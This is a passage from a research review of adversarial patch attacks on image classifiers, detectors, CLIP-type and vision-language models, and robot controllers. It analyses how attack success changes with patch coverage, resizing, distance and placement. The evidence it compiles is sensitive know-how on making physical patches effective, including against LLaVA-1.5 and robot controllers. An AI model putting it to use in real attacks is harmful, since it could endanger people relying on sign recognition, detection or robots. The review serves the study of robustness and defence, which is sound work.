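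That row also has a lower success rate. LaVAN tested only one size, so it did not show how large a valid-pixel patch must be to reach 90%. The Amsterdam notebook's patches, also made without rotation and scaling, provide some of the missing evidence. At 2% coverage, the upper limits of their success rates ran from 43% to 80% across targets, which includes LaVAN's 74.1%. At 8.2%, all five targets exceeded 96%. There is therefore no contradiction between a universal patch working fairly often at 2% coverage and one working nearly always at 10%.

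LaVAN remains a standard test for defences, including the one for small devices in *PatchBlock* (2026), but later papers sometimes credit it with more than it showed. In *Filtered-ViT* (2025), Khanal, Faid and Narayan say they chose it because even a 1% patch can "reliably induce misclassification", but Karmon and colleagues never tried a patch that small. Khanal and colleagues tested patches of 1% to 4% in the corners of ImageNet pictures, but only on networks with built-in defences, so their results don't show what a 1% patch does to an ordinary classifier.

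## How does success grow with coverage under different kinds of attack?

Under nearly every kind of attack that researchers have tested at several patch sizes, success rises steeply with coverage and then levels off, usually close to 100%. The coverage at which this rise happens depends on the attack. A white-box attacker who computes a separate patch for each picture can cause errors on most pictures at 1% coverage, while a patch that has to work on many pictures and on an unfamiliar network may almost never produce its target class at 5%.

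The table below puts later measurements on one scale, including some from three papers not yet discussed. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, attacked networks that classify small grey pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, tested five target classes at three patch sizes. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *InfraPatch*, attacked CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it to text descriptions, after adapting it to infrared images. Where a cell has two success rates, they are for the two models in the order listed.

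| Source | Goal and attack | Model | Placement rule | Success by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Untargeted, image-specific, white-box | ResNet-50 | Grid squares, no search | 0.5%: 30.6%; 1.0%: 59.3%; 1.5%: 77.1%; 2.0%: 87.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | Untargeted, image-specific, white-box | DeiT-small | Grid squares, no search | 0.5%: 61.5%; 1.0%: 95.4%; 1.5%: 99.9%; 2.0%: 100% |
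| Croce and colleagues | Untargeted, image-specific, black-box | VGG, ResNet | Searched with the pattern | 0.8%: 87.8%, 79.5% |
| Croce and colleagues | Untargeted, image-specific, white-box | VGG, ResNet | Searched with the pattern | 0.8%: 98.3%, 82.2% |
| *Seeing Isn't Believing* | Untargeted count, patch from a generator | ResNet | Guided | 0.13%: 19.3%; 0.5%: 80.2%; 2.0%: 97.8%; 8.2%: 99.99%; 32.7%: 100% |
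| *Seeing Isn't Believing* | Targeted, same patches | ResNet | Guided | 0.13%: 5.5%; 0.5%: 67.5%; 2.0%: 93.8%; 8.2%: 99.98%; 32.7%: 100% |
| Gu and colleagues | Targeted, image-specific, white-box | ResNet-50, DeiT-small | Grid squares, no search | 0.5%: 7.4%, 24.9% |
| Croce and colleagues | Targeted, image-specific, black-box | VGG, ResNet | Searched with the pattern | 3.2%: 72.7%, 55.6% |
| Croce and colleagues | Targeted, image-specific, white-box | VGG, ResNet | Searched with the pattern | 3.2%: 99.4%, 94.8% |
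| McCoyd and colleagues | Targeted, image-specific, white-box | VGG-16 on Fashion-MNIST | Best of all positions | 2.0%: 27%; 3.2%: 50%; 4.6%: 60% |
| McCoyd and colleagues | Targeted, image-specific, white-box | Small network on MNIST | Best of all positions | 2.0%: 19%; 4.6%: 45%; 8.2%: 80% |
| Hu and colleagues | Targeted, image-specific, white-box | Infrared-adapted CLIP | Best of up to five random positions | 3.0%: 92.7%; 5.0%: 95.2%; 6.9%: 97.0% |
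| Sen and Dasgupta | Targeted, five patches | ResNet-34 | Not stated | 2.0%: 0.04–81%; 4.6%: 68–92%; 8.2%: 93–98% |
| Croce and colleagues | Targeted, universal, black-box by queries | VGG | Random | 5.0%: 70.8% |
| Pintor and colleagues | Targeted, universal, transfer | Three ordinary networks | Random, near the centre | 5.0%: 1.7–10.6% |
| Pintor and colleagues | Targeted, universal, transfer | Three adversarially trained networks | Random, near the centre | 5.0%: 0.3–0.5% |

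At about 5% coverage, the success rate of targeted attacks ranges from 0.3% to 95%. Coverage alone therefore predicts very little, and a curve of success against patch size is meaningful only for a specific attack, model and placement rule.

### Patches made for a single picture

Gu and colleagues attacked one to four grid-aligned 16×16 squares of a 224×224 image. To compare the two kinds of network fairly, they trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small and used only images that both classified correctly.

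Adding squares raises the success rate more than it would if each square had an independent chance of fooling the classifier. If one square fools ResNet-50 on 30.6% of pictures, two independent chances would fool it on 1 − 0.694² = 51.8%.

| Squares | ResNet-50, measured | ResNet-50, if independent | DeiT-small, measured | DeiT-small, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | | 61.5% | |
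| 2 | 59.3% | 51.8% | 95.4% | 85.2% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 76.8% | 100% | 97.8% |

The measured rates are higher at every step than they would be if the squares acted independently, so the squares reinforce each other. The real effect is probably larger than the table suggests, because some pictures are harder to attack than others, and a picture that resists one square is likely to resist a second. This would pull the measured rates below the independent ones. Gu and colleagues also enlarged a single patch instead of adding squares, and DeiT-small was again easier to fool until the success rate reached 100% on both networks.

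At this size, causing a particular wrong answer is much harder than causing any wrong answer. One square made ResNet-50 predict a randomly chosen target class on 7.4% of pictures, about a quarter of its untargeted rate. For DeiT-small the figure was 24.9%, about two fifths of its untargeted rate.

Factors other than architecture also contribute to the gap between the two networks. Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in how they normalised weights and activations. The same one-patch attack fooled a version with one normalisation technique on 51.3% of pictures and a version with two on 71.1%.

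Croce and colleagues found that white-box access helped more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. In untargeted attacks on 500 ImageNet images, with a 20×20-pixel patch and 10,000 queries per image, their black-box random search came within 3 points of a white-box attack's success rate on ResNet and within 11 on VGG. For targeted attacks, they quadrupled the patch area to 40×40 pixels and allowed 50,000 queries, but random search still fell short of the white-box attack by 27 points on VGG and 39 on ResNet.

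The white-box results show that a patch covering 3.2% of the picture is large enough for nearly every targeted attack, but the black-box program often failed to find a pattern that exists. Half the untargeted attacks on ResNet finished within about 440 queries, whereas the median targeted attack used almost 35,000. The search method matters just as much. On VGG, with the same patch size and query limit, targeted success ranged from 5.1% for an older method based on reinforcement learning to 72.7% for the best of the new ones. A black-box size curve therefore depends partly on how well the attacker searches.

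### The same coverage on a much smaller picture

McCoyd and colleagues computed a separate patch for every possible location on each picture, taking up to 150 gradient steps per location, and counted a success if any location produced the target class. Even with access to the model's gradients and a free choice of location, the attacker succeeded with a 5×5 patch on only half of the 300 Fashion-MNIST pictures.

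That patch covers 3.2% of a 28×28 picture, exactly the same share as a 40×40 patch in a 224×224 picture. At that coverage, the white-box attack in Croce and colleagues' comparison succeeded on 94.8% to 99.4% of pictures. One likely reason for the difference is that the attacker controls only 25 grey values in the small patch, compared with 4,800 colour values in the large one (three for each of its 1,600 pixels).

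Other differences favour the Fashion-MNIST network. McCoyd and colleagues chose each target from the classes the network considered least likely, whereas Croce and colleagues chose targets at random. As part of a defence, McCoyd's group had also trained their networks on pictures with a random square blanked out, which probably taught the networks to rely less on any one region. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

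On MNIST, a 6×6 patch has 529 possible positions. It worked in at least one position on 45 of 100 pictures, and in an average of 41 positions on those pictures. Across all 100 pictures, a random position would have worked about 3.5% of the time.

### Patches made for many pictures

Universal patches need more area, as the 2017 results already suggested. Croce and colleagues computed 50×50 patches for ten random target classes by querying VGG. They scored each candidate patch on 30 training images, placing it at random positions, and drew new images and positions every 10,000 queries, up to 100,000 queries in total. On new images, the patches produced the target class 70.8% of the time. Patches of the same size computed on ResNet and transferred to VGG did so at most 3.3% of the time, so the difference comes from access to the attacked network.

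Sen and Dasgupta found that the patch size at which success rises most steeply depends on the target class. These are their targeted success rates on ResNet-34.

| Target class | 2.0% coverage | 4.6% coverage | 8.2% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 81.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| Cock | 78.8% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Electric guitar | 54.5% | 87.1% | 95.9% |
| Radio | 22.4% | 75.5% | 94.0% |
| Computer keyboard | 0.04% | 68.5% | 93.0% |

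Success depends almost entirely on the choice of target at 2% coverage, but the choice hardly matters at 8.2%. The keyboard patch goes from useless to fairly reliable when its side grows from 32 to 48 pixels. This jump is less visible in the average success rate over the five targets, which rises from 47% to 83% over the same step.

Sen and Dasgupta's exact values may be unreliable. They come from the same patch sizes and network as the Amsterdam notebook, and if Sen and Dasgupta also reused its evaluation code, the same repeated pasting inflated their rates. Their results on two other networks are also odd. The cock patch never exceeded 1% on GoogleNet, although four other patches reached 96% to 99% there. Since the cock patch failed at every size on GoogleNet but worked on another network, a failed computation seems more likely than a lack of area.

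### The 2025 size series

*Seeing Isn't Believing* covers the widest range of sizes, from 8×8 to 128×128 pixels on a ResNet. A generator network produces the patches, with penalties that keep them looking natural. Success rises fastest between 8×8 and 16×16 pixels, from 19.3% to 80.2% for untargeted attacks and from 5.5% to 67.5% for targeted ones. Targeted success is 28% of untargeted success at 8×8, 84% at 16×16 and 96% at 32×32, so as patches grow, forcing a chosen label becomes almost as easy as causing any error.

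The series almost certainly describes guided placement, although the appendix with the data doesn't name a placement rule. Its 32×32 values are identical to those in the main results for patches placed at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, which marks the regions that contribute most to a class score. Patches of that size caused errors on 5.0% of pictures when placed at random, so the curve would look very different under another rule.

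Several details make the series too unreliable to justify reporting it to two decimal places. The 64×64 row matches the main results for a vision transformer, with targeted success of 99.98%, whereas the main result for ResNet-50 was 99.28%. The definition of success also changes between the main text and the appendix. The appendix formula divides all wrong answers by all pictures, but ResNet-50 got about 25% of the pictures wrong without any patch, so a rate of 19.3% is impossible unless the count leaves those pictures out. Finally, the attack is labelled "black-box", but the network that guides the placement is itself a ResNet-50, and training follows the gradient of the target class's confidence.

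Its comparison with older attacks is even harder to accept. It reports 11.3% targeted success for the 2017 attack at 8.2% coverage, but the Amsterdam notebook's version of that attack exceeded 96% at the same coverage, and Gittings and colleagues measured 88% to 91% at 10%. The low figure must result from how the older patches were computed or placed, so it is not evidence of how much area that attack needs.

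### Errors without the target class

Untargeted and targeted success can also differ at a fixed patch size. Pintor and colleagues pasted each of their ten 50×50 patches into 5,000 pictures and tested networks that had not been used to compute the patches. Three of these networks had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attacker has altered slightly all over. The fourth column is a lower limit calculated from the two accuracies.

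| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Untargeted success, at least | Target ranked first | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 32.7% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 40.8% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, A | 62.5% | 49.5% | 20.8% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, B | 64.1% | 48.6% | 24.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
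| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, C | 53.5% | 38.5% | 28.0% | 0.3% | 3.9% |

The adversarially trained networks almost never gave the target class, but they still misclassified at least a fifth of the pictures they had classified correctly before. Counting only targeted success would make them look nearly immune. On GoogLeNet and Inception v3, the target reached the top ten in over 40% of pictures, so the patches did move predictions toward the target, but not far enough to make it the top prediction. The adversarially trained networks showed little sign of even this shift.

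Many of those remaining errors could come from covering 5% of the picture near its centre. Pintor and colleagues tested randomly generated patches and found that accuracy with them was close to a linear function of accuracy without a patch. They plotted those results but did not tabulate the drop for each network, so the share of errors due to covering is hard to estimate. The experiment also does not show that adversarial training stops targeted patches in general. An attacker with white-box access to one of these networks could compute a patch for it, and would probably succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

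### CLIP-type models and other current systems

No one appears to have published a curve of attack success against patch size for an unmodified CLIP classifier on ordinary photographs. The closest is by Hu and colleagues, who turned 300 photographs from 30 categories into synthetic infrared images, adapted several models to them, and tried to make each model classify the images as giraffes. Their patches use only shades of grey. The attack tries up to five random positions for ten steps each, stops if one works, and otherwise continues at the most promising one.

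On CLIP, the attack succeeded on 153, 157 and 160 of 165 pictures as coverage rose from 3.0% to 6.9%. A difference of seven pictures is too small to show much about how success grows with coverage, and the 95% confidence interval for the middle size, 90.7% to 97.5%, includes the other two rates. The rise in success must happen below 3% coverage, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. Squares of the same size filled with random grey values never produced the target, so hiding part of the picture doesn't explain the result.

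Patch size made more difference for BLIP-2, a captioning model. The share of its captions mentioning a giraffe rose from 76.7% to 86.0% and then 89.7% as the patch grew. The attack on LLaVA-1.5 only had to change the model's answer from "no" to "yes" when it was asked whether the picture contained a giraffe, and it succeeded on every picture at all three sizes.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computes universal patches on a pool of CLIP-type models and varies the number of models rather than the patch size. Untargeted success on ImageNet was 48.1% with a pool of 16 models, 54.9% with 32, and 99.9% with 64. A larger pool can thus raise a transferred patch's success, as extra area does in other attacks. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026), universal attacks again needed more patches than attacks on single pictures, because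 the sensitive regions differ from picture to picture.

For ordinary classifiers, the most useful recent curve is the one by Dutta and Zhang for a Swin transformer, described earlier.

The clearest new curves come from robot controllers, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Because these are not classifiers, only the shape of the curves is comparable. In a white-box attack on the controller OpenVLA, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports modest success up to 1% coverage, 77% at 2%, 99% at 5% and 100% beyond that. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) transferred a universal patch from one controller to another. The robot completed 79.8% of its tasks with a 3% patch, 61.5% at 5%, 39.0% at 7% and 20.8% at 10%. Attack success again rises steeply at small sizes with white-box access, but more slowly with transfer, where it is still rising at 10%.

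### Why more area helps

A larger patch lets the attacker choose more pixel values. With an image-specific patch, an ideal attacker never does worse with more area, because they can put the best small patch inside the large one and fill the rest with the image's own pixels, which reproduces the smaller attack exactly. If measured success for such an attack falls as the patch grows, the computation has failed to find the best pattern. The guarantee doesn't hold for universal patches, because their extra pixels replace different content in each image.

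A larger patch also affects more of the network's internal features, since each early filter responds only to a small neighbourhood. Croce and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the spread of the changed pixels matters as well as their number. Changing 50 separate pixels anywhere in the picture, about 0.1% of its area, made VGG misclassify 98.2% of pictures and ResNet 95.8%. A single block with eight times as many pixels had success rates of 87.8% and 79.5%. The figures for separate pixels include pictures that the networks already got wrong, but that can't account for most of the gap. Scattered pixels can disturb many neighbourhoods at once, and the attacker can pick the most sensitive ones.

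Against a vision transformer, a patch's success can depend on how it lines up with the tokens. Gu and colleagues found that one 16×16 patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of pictures when it filled a token exactly and on 47.9% when they placed it without regard to the grid. A square patch needs sides almost two tokens long to be sure of containing a whole token wherever it lands. *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports that, against a transformer with 32×32 tokens, a 32×32 patch in the exact centre, where it coincides with one token, caused errors on 98.0% of pictures, but one at the Grad-CAM peak did so on only 33.4%. Enlarging the patch at the Grad-CAM peak to 64×64 pixels raised its success to 99.9%. Alignment may partly explain these differences, but not fully, because randomly placed 64×64 patches also contain a whole token and succeeded only 27.6% of the time.

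Hiding the object contributes little until the patch is large, as Gu and colleagues' tests with naturally corrupted squares show.

| Squares corrupted | Share of picture | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 | 49% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 | 82% | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 196 | 100% | 49.8% | 38.9% |

Corrupting a sixth of the picture with scattered noise caused fewer errors than a single adversarial square did. A solid patch in the middle of the object would hide more of it than the noise does, so these error rates may understate the effect of one large block.

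### A toy model of averaging

A simple calculation shows why a little extra area can help so much. It is an illustration with invented quantities, not a description of any tested network. Suppose that a network divides the picture into N = 49 equal cells, computes class scores for each cell and averages them. Many convolutional networks do end by averaging a 7×7 grid. Each clean cell favours the true class over the target by m, and each of the n cells under the patch favours the target by g. The target wins when

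n·g > (N − n)·m, or g > m(N − n)/n

One cell has to outweigh 48 others, so it needs a score advantage of 48m. Five cells need 8.8m each, and ten need only 3.9m. Going from one cell to ten cuts the advantage each cell needs by a factor of about twelve, because each added cell gives the patch a vote and takes one from the true class. A patch that only hides its cells, with g = 0, never changes the answer as long as one clean cell is left.

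To turn this into a success rate, suppose that valid pixel values limit g to 24 units and that m varies evenly between 0 and 4 units across pictures.

| Cells under the patch | Coverage | Strength needed per cell | Pictures that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 48m | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 23.5m | 25.5% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 8.8m | 68.2% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 6m | 100% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 3.9m | 100% |

The same formula accounts for some of the differences between attacks. An untargeted attack only needs the closest rival class to outscore the true class, so m is smaller. McCoyd and colleagues chose unlikely target classes, which makes m larger. A universal patch can't exploit the details of a single image, so it reaches a lower g.

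The model's biggest omission is the receptive field. In a deep network, a unit in the final grid can respond to pixels far outside its own cell, so a patch over one cell also changes the scores of its neighbours and may need much less than 48m. This helps explain how real patches succeed at 1% or 2% coverage. The model also treats all clean cells alike, although cells on the object usually carry more evidence than cells on the background. It also keeps g constant, although a larger patch has room for more convincing features.

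Equal weights are an especially poor assumption for vision transformers, because attention computes a weighted average whose weights depend on the content of the tokens. If the patch receives a share a of the total weight, it wins when g > m(1 − a)/a. This threshold is again 48m at an equal share of 1/49, but only m at a share of one half. Gu and colleagues argue that a single token fools DeiT by drawing nearly all the attention to itself. When they made the network spread its attention more evenly, it became harder to fool. A network that divides pictures in the same way but has no attention was fooled by one square on 31.4% of pictures, about as often as ResNet-50.

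### Why the curves flatten

A success rate measures the share of pictures that cross a threshold, so it stops rising once they all have. In the toy model, covering ten cells instead of seven widens the margin over the true class but does not raise the success rate, because seven cells already flip every picture. With real pictures, the last few to flip tend to be those the network classifies with the greatest confidence, so the final points of success require the most added area. In the 2025 series, going from 64×64 to 128×128 pixels quadrupled the area and added 0.01 points to untargeted success.

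Results are least stable on the steep part of the curve, where many pictures are close to the threshold. *Hidden in Plain Sight* repeated each attack from three random starting points. The results differed most at 2% to 3% coverage and not at all once success reached 100%.

Patch size therefore affects whether an experiment can show differences between attacks. Dutta and Zhang tested the 2017 attack, LaVAN and their own on four networks with patches covering 14% of the picture, and all twelve success rates were between 93.6% and 100%. The three attacks look almost equally strong at that size, but they might differ greatly at 2%. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5 had a 100% success rate at 3%, 5% and 7% for the same reason, which Hu and colleagues rightly call a ceiling effect rather than evidence that size doesn't matter.

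Success can level off well below 100%. On DenseNet-161, Sen and Dasgupta's balloon patch succeeded on 14.7%, 35.4% and 40.3% of pictures at the three sizes. The last step nearly doubled the patch's area but added only about five points, and the patch still failed on more than half the pictures. In such cases, the pattern or its placement is more likely to be limiting success than the area.

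## What happens when a patch is resized or seen from farther away?

When a finished patch shrinks, it covers less of the picture and loses fine detail. Most of the size curves described so far show only the effect of area, because the attackers computed a new patch for each size. These curves show how well a patch designed to be small can work, but not what happens when someone photographs a printed patch from twice as far away. A few curves do come from shrinking a finished patch. For example, Kimhi and colleagues made their 25×25 and 10×10 patches by shrinking 50×50 ones.

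### How resampling removes detail

A program shrinks a picture by calculating each new pixel from the old ones, which is called resampling. A common default is bilinear interpolation, which *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes step by step. The program finds the point in the old picture where the centre of the new pixel would fall, then averages the four old pixels around that point, giving more weight to the nearer ones.

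Suppose that two 4×4 patches contain only black pixels (0) and white pixels (1), eight of each, and a program halves their sides.

| Patch | Rows before | Rows after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine checkerboard | 0 1 0 1 / 1 0 1 0 / 0 1 0 1 / 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 0.5 / 0.5 0.5 |
| Coarse checkerboard | 0 0 1 1 / 0 0 1 1 / 1 1 0 0 / 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 / 1 0 |

Each new pixel falls midway between four old ones. In the fine pattern, two of those are black and two are white, so the whole patch turns grey, while the coarse pattern stays intact.

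Even slight shrinking damages the finest detail. If the same method reduces a 50×50 patch of one-pixel stripes to 45×45, some new pixels fall almost on top of an old one and keep its colour, while others fall halfway between a black stripe and a white one and turn grey. On average, the stripes lose half their contrast. A one-pixel checkerboard loses three quarters because its pixels blend both horizontally and vertically.

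The damage also depends on the resampling method. When a patch shrinks to a quarter of its side length, each new pixel replaces sixteen old ones. Plain bilinear interpolation uses four of the sixteen, box resampling averages them all, and nearest-neighbour resampling copies one, which can turn a fine checkerboard entirely black or white.

Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, tested how much a classifier attack depends on fine detail by blurring a patch without changing its size. The 70×70-pixel patch covered 9.8% of the picture and targeted ResNet-50. Shao computed it on one trained copy of the network and tested it on another, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A light blur, three pixels wide, cut targeted success from 89.4% to 47.8%, while shifting all the patch's colours by the same amount left it at 90.8%. Blur reduced the success of a patch restricted to a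 narrow range of brightness even more, from 74.2% to 10.1%.

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, found a similar dependence in an attack on YOLOv2, an object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a picture. Niederhut printed a repeating pattern on a shirt to stop the detector from finding the person wearing it. The pattern succeeded in 89% of video frames at full resolution, 79% when the frames were shrunk to half their width and height, and 7% at a quarter. The shirt filled the same share of the frame each time, so lost coverage can't explain the drop. Shrinking the frames would not normally make a person easier to detect either.

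Enlarging a patch adds area without adding detail. Shao used bilinear interpolation to enlarge the patch with the narrow brightness range. Its success rate rose from 74.2% at 9.8% coverage to 83.4% at 14.1%, 87.4% at 19.1% and 88.4% at 25%. Shao also found that an enlarged patch did worse than one computed at the larger size.

### How distance changes coverage

If a patch of width S faces a camera at distance Z, its width in the picture is

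s = f·S/Z

where f depends on the camera's zoom. Its height shrinks by the same factor, so coverage is proportional to 1/Z². Doubling the distance quarters the coverage, as in this example for a square patch in a 224×224 picture.

| Distance | Side in the picture | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 71 pixels | 10% |
| 2 m | 35 pixels | 2.5% |
| 4 m | 18 pixels | 0.6% |

Published size curves, such as the Amsterdam notebook's, may not show how a single patch would perform at these coverages. The notebook's 32×32 patch is a different pattern from its 64×64 one, so the smaller patch's success rate doesn't show how well the larger patch would do at twice the distance.

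Tilting the patch also reduces its apparent area, and at 60 degrees it looks about half as wide. In simulations by Lennon and colleagues, targeted success dropped steeply at around 60 degrees and was zero in almost every case by 70 degrees, even for patches computed using tilts of up to 60 degrees.

Some systems crop the object out of the camera picture and enlarge it before classifying it. A patch stuck to the object then covers the same share of the classifier's input at any distance, but enlarging the picture doesn't recover the detail lost to distance. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes a physical test in which patches along the edges of traffic signs, designed with white-box access to a sign classifier, fooled it nearly 80% of the time. Success was similar across viewing angles but fell with distance, even though the researchers sampled the pictures at high resolution. They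 attribute the fall partly to poorer sampling quality at long range.

An attacker can make up for distance by printing a larger patch or getting closer, and Brown and colleagues needed their printed patch to fill more of the picture before it affected the phone app. But the right print size is hard to judge. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), researchers computed a 160×160-pixel patch for satellite pictures in which each pixel spans 0.3 metres, so the patch would be 48 metres wide on the ground. They printed it about 1.2 metres wide and filmed it from a drone, which flew much lower than a satellite, but found no frame in which any of their patches worked as intended.

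They suspected that scale was the main cause and tested this digitally. In the picture they show, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. They tried six resampling methods and chose box resampling for this picture because it did the least damage. Shrinking the background while leaving the patch alone also removed the effect, so blending during the patch's own resizing can't be the whole explanation. Detectors often rescale their input to a standard size, so the patch's pixels may have changed even then. One picture isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

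### Computing a patch at one size and testing it at another

Fendley and colleagues studied how patches trained at some sizes perform at others, using a white-box attack on ResNet-50. They trained patches for 100 target classes over a limited range of sizes, then tested each patch over the full range, at random positions on 512 pictures. The training range ran either from a chosen size up to the maximum or from the minimum up to a chosen size.

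Patches computed at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches computed at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues suggest that a larger patch has so many pixels that the computation relies less on any one of them and finds patterns that still work when shrunk, but they did not test this explanation separately. Patches computed for more rotation angles worked better on average but had lower peak success, which is what "jack of all trades" in the paper's title refers to.

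They also found that success fell sharply once the patch's side dropped below 30% of the picture's edge, or 9% coverage. The Amsterdam patches did well at half that coverage, but each was made for a single size and for one of only five target classes. The 9% threshold is therefore specific to the patches and targets they tested.

Lennon and colleagues, from the same group, later tested whether a patch computed over several distances tolerates changes in scale better. They again used ResNet-50, with 15 target classes in three tiers of difficulty. The table gives targeted success averaged over a simulated range of 10 metres. The metres are arbitrary units, so only the ratios between distances matter.

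| Training distance | Five easiest targets | Five middle targets | Five hardest targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m only | 31% | 22% | 4% |
| 6–8 m | 53% | 41% | 13% |
| 5–9 m | 56% | 52% | 14% |
| 4–10 m | 67% | 57% | 20% |

Training patches over the widest range of distances more than doubled average success in every tier. A patch covers 6.25 times as much of the image at 4 metres as at 10, so these patches had to work at very different sizes. They still worked better at closer distances, even within the range used to train them. Lennon and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra detail that a larger patch can show.

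Niederhut tested each combination of two training sizes and two printed sizes in a physical experiment. The experiment targeted person detection, so its success rates are not comparable with those for classifiers. Niederhut computed a "standard" patch at 30% of the size of the box around a person and a "size-optimised" patch at 20%, then printed each on two shirts, once at 35×25 cm and once at 25×19 cm, or about 54% of the larger area. One person wore each shirt two metres from the camera, turning slightly to each side. An attack succeeded in a frame if YOLOv2 failed to detect the person.

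| Patch | Large print | Small print |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, computed at 30% | 43% | 22% |
| Size-optimised, computed at 20% | 0% | 2% |

A checkerboard control shirt had a success rate of 0%. On the small print, the standard patch beat the size-optimised patch by 20 points, even though the size-optimised patch was the better match between training and printed size, so that match can't be all that matters. Printed size alone can't explain the results either, because the large size-optimised patch failed completely. The standard patch's success on the small print fits the finding that patches computed at a large size still work fairly well when shrunk.

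The evidence is thin, however. Niederhut computed only one patch at each training size, so the size-optimised patch may have been a poor one. The roughly 200 frames per shirt also came from a single six-second video. Niederhut suggests that useful gradients may be hard to find when computing very small patches. That difficulty would come from how small patches are made rather than how they are viewed.

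### Patches built from larger regions

Shrinking a patch can destroy its fine detail, so an attacker can try to design one without any. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) built patches from superpixels, small regions of uniform colour. At each step, their program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions and gives each region its average colour. It then adjusts the patch using the detector's gradient, averaged over each region so that all the region's pixels change colour together. The boundaries between regions move as the colours change.

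They attacked YOLOv2 on photographs of people and measured average precision, which summarizes how well a detector finds people. A lower score means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random pixels | 92.23 |
| Older patch, computed pixel by pixel | 24.97 |
| Patch grouped into regions only after training | 30.64 |
| Superpixel patch, 4,000 regions | 22.23 |
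| Superpixel patch, 3,600 regions | 16.28 |

Grouping pixels after training did not help, so the attack has to account for the regions while computing the patch. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions were ineffective, so an attacker can also remove too much detail. Bagley and colleagues had made patches with many different settings. If they chose the best two for this comparison, that choice could explain some of the lead over the older patch.

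The table gives one score per patch, not one per size, so it doesn't isolate resistance to shrinking. In the physical test, however, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 metres. The superpixel patches did better than the older one at most distances. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but erratically, with large spikes in the detector's scores.

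A patch that must work both near and far may still be able to include fine detail. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which studies attacks on robots with wrist-mounted cameras, first computes coarse patterns at long viewing distances and then adds fine detail at short ones.

### Fixed patches in reconstructed scenes

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) developed a way to test one fixed patch from many viewpoints without photographing it from each one. They photograph a real scene from several sides and reconstruct it as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a program can render from new camera positions. They compute a patch for one view, called the anchor view, and attach it to an object's surface in the reconstruction. Then they move the virtual camera and record where the attack succeeds.

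To check the method, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including a stop sign, a book and a laptop, and photographed them. They then rendered pictures from the same camera positions and gave both sets to a vision transformer. They also tested a simpler method, which warps the flat patch to fit the new view and pastes it onto a rendered picture. The table gives the targeted success rates.

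| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
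| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

For patches seen nearly head-on, the success rate in the photographs barely changed between the first two distance ranges, then fell to 24.7% beyond 3 metres. AdvScene overestimates success at that range by about 15 to 17 points, probably because small reconstruction errors matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. Its overall success rate is within a point of the rate in the photographs, but this is partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The flat overlay makes a worse error, predicting 59.9% success for close, steeply angled views in which the real patch almost never worked.

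The distances are hard to convert into the share of the picture that the patch covers. By default, the patch takes up 20% of the object, so a patch on a stop sign is much larger than one on a book and covers more of the picture at the same distance. Different objects may also make up most of the data in different rows, which could explain why steep angles did not harm the attack at 1 to 3 metres but ruined it at closer range.

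Yuan and Zhang rendered 59 object scenes from a public collection, with 2,457 views per scene, and attacked a vision transformer, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Targeted attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view and less often as the camera's distance or angle changed. Zooming in raised the success rate until it levelled off or the frame cropped out the surroundings. Larger patches generally did better, but patches of every size were less effective outside a certain range of distances.

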